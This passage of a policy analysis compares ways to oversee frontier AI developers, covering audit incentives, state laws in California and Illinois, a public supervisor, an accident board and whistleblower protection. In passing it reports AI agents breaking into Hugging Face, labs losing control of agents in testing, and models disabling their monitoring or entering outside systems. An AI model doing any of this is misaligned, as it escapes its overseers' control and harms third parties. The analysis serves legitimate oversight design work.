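The finding about incentives is the most useful one for AI. Gujarat's auditors had formal qualifications and could lose their licences for cheating, but they still reported what their clients wanted. They became much more truthful when the client no longer chose them, paid them or controlled whether anyone checked their work. The companies in the White House accord will choose their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. METR takes no fee from the developers it reviews, but it still needs their consent, and the Gujarat experiment does not show how much removing payment alone helps.

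AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's auditors did, because there are few of them and a well-known organisation that overlooked a serious danger could lose its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but they note that a handful of large firms dominated auditing and credit ratings in the United States and still did not report reliably without oversight.

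Re-checking is harder to copy because AI safety has few limits or test methods as settled as Gujarat's. The state's dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and colleges used the same standard method to measure it. If an auditor's readings were always much lower than the colleges', the auditor was probably at fault. In AI safety, two honest testers can disagree. Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against different targets and reached different conclusions about its ability to break into hardened systems. Under a scheme that paid testers for agreeing with a second opinion, one of them might have lost pay despite careful work.

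Re-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Re-checks would also work for simple questions about a company's conduct, such as whether it completed a required test before release or who had access to a model's weights. A second auditor could examine a random sample of the same records and check whether the first had reported them correctly.

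Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were auditing the plants, and more auditing capacity was available than the reform needed. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier developer, and their skills differ. A random draw might send experts in deceptive behaviour to judge a company's defences against theft. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, so reassigning them every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex.

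It would also be harder to tell whether a similar reform of AI audits worked. The economists could compare hundreds of plants and measure their pollution directly. There are only a few frontier developers, and the disasters that safety audits are meant to prevent are rare, so a government could not tell from a few years without a disaster that its auditors were honest.

New York's experience illustrates a different weakness, letting a company decide whether a rule covers it. The frontier AI laws in California and the EU partly avoid this problem because they rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gives a score. But the problem returns when a company interprets its own safety framework, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment.

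A duty to publish audits could also give AI developers a reason to hide bad results, as it did for New York's employers. A prosecutor or an injured customer could use an unfavourable audit in court, and the cost might far exceed the fine for withholding it. New York's employers could hide audits more easily because the city kept no central register of them. If employers had been required to send every audit to the city, officials would at least have known which ones were missing from employers' websites.

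## Proposals for audit, reporting and independent supervision

Gujarat's auditors became more truthful once factories no longer chose them, paid them or controlled whether anyone checked their work. Anyone designing oversight for frontier developers must also decide who chooses and pays the overseer and who controls whether its work is checked, as well as what it may see and what happens after a bad report. Current proposals give the main job to private auditors, government-approved verifiers, auditors that companies must hire by law, a public supervisor, or an accident investigator. All of them work better if employees can safely report what they know.

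### Audits graded by how much they can establish

Miles Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine whole companies and use four "AI Assurance Levels" to state how much confidence their findings deserve.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
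|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and the company's written statements | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of release decisions, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample |
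| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, process or decision, as events happen | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor tests the model but mostly takes the company's word about its conduct. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, compares release checklists with what staff say happened, and confirms that the model it examined is the one on sale. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of test results, but probably not organised fraud. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Level 4 borrows from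 arms control and might one day help to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and say the most advanced should reach level 2 soon. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the lower ones may be optimistic, since METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits alone. But even a $1 million audit would be only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

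The auditor would give its full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The auditor could refuse to endorse a claim, but it could not fine the company or stop a release. A high assurance level doesn't mean a company is safe, because an auditor can be very confident that the safeguards are poor.

The main difficulty is that a developer with something to hide can choose the shallowest audit or none. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits before buying AI systems, and insurers could require them before covering a developer. To keep auditors honest, they also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

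Customer pressure works best on products. A model used only by the developer's own staff has no customers to insist on an audit. However, a government buying the company's other models could require an audit of the whole company in the contract.

### Verifiers that a government approves

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a bill that had changed greatly since it was introduced. The law sets up a way to approve AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

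Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against a claim for damages, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have won damages from the company or the developer.

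The defence would also have weakened the certifiers' reasons to be strict. Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion for an accident. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so complete immunity is worth about that much to the developer, however carelessly the certifier checked the model. Certifiers competing for its business would gain by making certification easy. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which a careless certifier risked nothing worse than losing its designation. It also noted that applicants would have audited their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

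A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought that AI changed too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate and that private experts could keep standards up to date. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that this did not require immunity, because if a certifier set good standards, a company could already tell a court that it had followed them. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence.

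By the following summer, the bill no longer included the liability shield and proposed a seven-member state commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) says the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that went well beyond that minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in every industry from healthcare to finance. Amendments in late August removed the commission and its standards.

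The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Verifiers may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the results. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A June version of that bill, recorded by CalMatters, set a January 2029 deadline for the registry.

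The liability shield now consists only of a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This makes a lenient certificate less valuable, because a court can ask how the verifier reached its conclusion. But the company still chooses and pays the verifier, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform, and the state has not specified what level of safety a verifier should demand.

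The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill set no minimum experience for verifiers and did not require anyone to validate their methods. These are serious gaps, though the agency could fill them when it writes its criteria. The alliance also feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case someone sued them. Despite the expense to companies, this pressure may be SB 813's most useful effect, since the bill has no other way to get a reluctant developer to hire a verifier. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI was more favorable than its trade association, calling California's laws a step in the right direction and saying it would prefer a federal requirement.

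In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the act would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, so a company could not pass simply by promising very little. A federal centre would license the verifiers, review their findings and refer cases to the US Attorney General.

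Under the draft, developers would still hire their own verifiers, so verifiers might still be lenient. The centre could reduce that risk by assigning verifiers itself, or by sending a second team to repeat part of each audit and revoking the licences of verifiers that missed obvious faults.

### Audits that a statute requires

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto it, calling the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove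 just as dangerous.

After the Hugging Face breach, supporters of SB 1047 called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to guard against loss of control. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the breach.

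It is hard to know whether an audit would have prevented the breach. SB 1047's audits would have begun only in 2026, and a yearly audit could easily have finished after July. More plausibly, the law would have given auditors time to practise. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

Other audit requirements also failed. SB 53 lost its audit clause before it passed, as did California bills on companion chatbots and AI in healthcare. New York's RAISE Act originally had one, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says legislators "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Business groups in California argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no settled procedures or rules of conduct. They had a point, but few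 firms will train AI auditors if the law doesn't require anyone to hire them.

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets these terms:

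- Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but not according to the results.
- The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.
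- The report must say whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess internal controls, including whether the responsible managers have real authority. The lead auditor must sign it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

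The company may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, so officials start with an edited version. The company must explain its redactions and keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. A prosecutor who sued could probably obtain the full report.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no formal auditing experience.

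Because the report can lead to a lawsuit, companies have a reason to discourage candour. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audits could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review which parts of the process legal privilege might protect. A company might route awkward discussions through its lawyers or choose an auditor who writes vaguely. Illinois tries to counter this with the publication deadline. In New York City, an employer could hide a bad audit because nobody knew which employers were required to have one. Illinois will have a register of the few companies large enough to need an audit, so a missing report should be obvious. But like SB 53, the law does little about frameworks that commit developers to almost nothing.

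Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules are at least as strict and also require independent audits. Congress could still override state law.

### A public supervisor that can stop a model

In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs and suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for its ability to automate AI research and for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could have a model's release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

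Under a framework that Anthropic published with the essay, the testers would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, they would then say whether they agreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were reasonable. The company could stop them from revealing confidential information but not from criticizing its conduct. To keep testers financially independent, Anthropic suggests government money or a pooled fund.

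An agency could learn more if it also put its own inspectors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. An AI inspector with the same kind of access could read safety logs, attend the meeting where managers approve a model for staff use, and call in specialists when something looked wrong. The agency could then order the company to stop using the model until it fixed the problem.

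Parts of this system already exist. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and order a model off the market, but it has no inspectors working inside developers. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to build or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and unlike a licence, the filing does not require anyone to approve the company's models. In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released one without taking part.

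The FAA's own history is the best argument against relying on such an agency. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and regulators did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI agency would be tempted to delegate too, since developers employ many of the people who understand the technology. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see its problems as the company does.

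Supporters of independent supervision can point to the FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA acted in March 2019, later than many other countries, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Boeing needed the FAA's approval to resume flights, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to restart training after its two pauses in 2026. An agency can also rotate inspectors among companies every few years and have outside specialists check their work.

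Agreeing on a test for releasing a model would be harder. Britain's AI Security Institute has told the prime minister that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. An agency that demanded proof of safety might therefore have to block all such systems, while one that accepted less would have to decide how much danger the public should bear. Elected politicians should make that choice openly, before the agency faces its first difficult case.

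As with OpenAI's proposals for SB 53, the cost could favour established developers. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in Amodei's proposal, although a high computing threshold would spare most small firms. Even without the proposal, the government may intervene. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. An agency with published tests and a right of appeal would at least make such decisions more predictable.

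### An investigator that does not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board, not the FAA, leads investigations into the causes of air crashes in the United States. It is a separate agency with permanent investigators and public funding. The board can issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the transportation secretary must answer. The law bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so its investigators can discuss causes without deciding who should pay.

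Aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

An equivalent board for AI could carry out the root-cause investigations that METR has proposed, with or without the developer's consent. It could interview staff, rerun the models involved, and require companies to preserve transcripts. To learn of failures early, it would need much broader reporting rules than current state laws contain. Developers would have to report, for example, any model that entered an outside system without permission or disabled its monitoring, even if nobody was harmed.

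Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, but uses the same four definitions of such an incident. OpenAI's agents could break into another company, as they did Hugging Face, without clearly triggering the reporting requirement. Illinois also keeps the reports out of public records, which protects a company's secrets from competitors. But the reports go to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, so the company's lawyers have little reason to favour a frank one.

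However, protecting reports could help a guilty company. A developer might describe deliberate misconduct to the board and then argue that prosecutors could not pursue it. The usual solution is to protect the report and the board's analysis, but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor could still subpoena the same logs and question the same managers, and the law could exclude deliberate violations from protection. After a plane crash, for example, the FAA and prosecutors can act without relying on the safety board's conclusions.

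The board would have work to do even though disasters seldom happen. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The board would have to compete with other overseers to hire people who could make sense of thousands of agent transcripts. Since it would have no inspections to run or licences to issue, it could start with a small staff and investigate only the most informative cases.

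### Employees as a source of information

An employee may know about a broken promise months before an auditor arrives. Legal protection matters because an employee who reports it risks a job, and sometimes valuable company shares, to help people outside the company.

Illinois's rules largely match California's. According to Latham & Watkins, they protect the same group of risk staff and require a similar anonymous internal channel, but also let employees take a concern to the state's emergency agency. Cooley does not list such protections among the features Illinois's law shares with New York's.

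Federal whistleblower protection depends heavily on what the employee reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It would protect an employee of a listed AI developer who reported that the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but probably not one who reported only that a safeguard was missing.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who reported a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second ground matters because many safety promises are not backed by federal law. Someone who lost their job for reporting could complain to the Department of Labor and later go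 to court.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and they may report to an authority without telling the company first. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for tips in November 2025. But most of the leading developers' research staff work in the United States. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't use them to challenge a dismissal.

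Companies have reason to worry that a mistaken employee will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Protecting reports to officials, who can keep them confidential, creates less of that risk than protecting leaks to journalists. But it requires officials who can understand the reports and have the power to follow them up.

### One skipped safeguard under each design

A hypothetical case shows the differences more clearly. A large developer's framework says that staff may not use a model with a High cybersecurity rating until a monitoring system can block its dangerous actions. On 1 March 2028, the system isn't ready, but managers let 2,000 employees use the model anyway. Nobody is harmed, and on 1 June the company releases the model with the monitoring in place and states that it has followed its framework throughout.

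| Design | Who could find out | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 audit | Probably nobody | Never | Nothing |
| Level 2 audit | The auditor, if it samples the records of this launch | Probably some months later | Tell the board and refuse to confirm that the company followed its rules |
| California's approved verifiers | A verifier, if the company hires one and lets it examine staff use | When the company chooses | Report to the company |
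| Illinois's yearly audit | The auditor, then the state and the public through a redacted report | Around January 2029, if the auditor finishes in December | The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Public supervisor with resident inspectors | An inspector | Within days | The agency could stop staff from using the model until the monitoring worked |
| Accident investigator | Nobody, unless the model causes a reportable incident | Soon after the company reports the incident | Find the cause and recommend changes |

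Amodei's proposal would have little effect before June if the agency examined models only at release. By then the monitoring would be working, and the model might pass every test. The agency would need inspectors, or at least a right to examine internal use, to find out what had happened in March.

Illinois could receive an earlier clue, because it has copied California's rule that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A summary might arrive around the time of the release. But the company would write it, and if it described the monitoring plan without saying that it was late, it might not alarm an official. A materially misleading omission would be a further violation, but someone would have to discover it.

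The level 2 auditor could also miss the breach if managers had marked monitoring as working on the launch checklist. To find it, the auditor would have to interview an engineer who knew that monitoring was not working, or compare the checklist with the system's logs. At this level, the scheme assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor.

Suppose instead that the model breaks into a supplier's server on 20 April and steals nothing. Under a broad reporting rule, the company would have to report the break-in to the accident board once it noticed, and the board could trace it to the missing safeguard. Under the California and Illinois definitions, the company would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt.

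A risk analyst at the company could change the timing under almost any of these arrangements by reporting the breach on 2 March. A resident inspector could check the system that afternoon. In Illinois, the Attorney General could start asking questions ten months before the audit report came out. A level 2 auditor would know which launch to examine, if the law or the audit contract protected the analyst for speaking to a private firm. California's approved verifiers might have no role, since a tip would not oblige the company to hire one.
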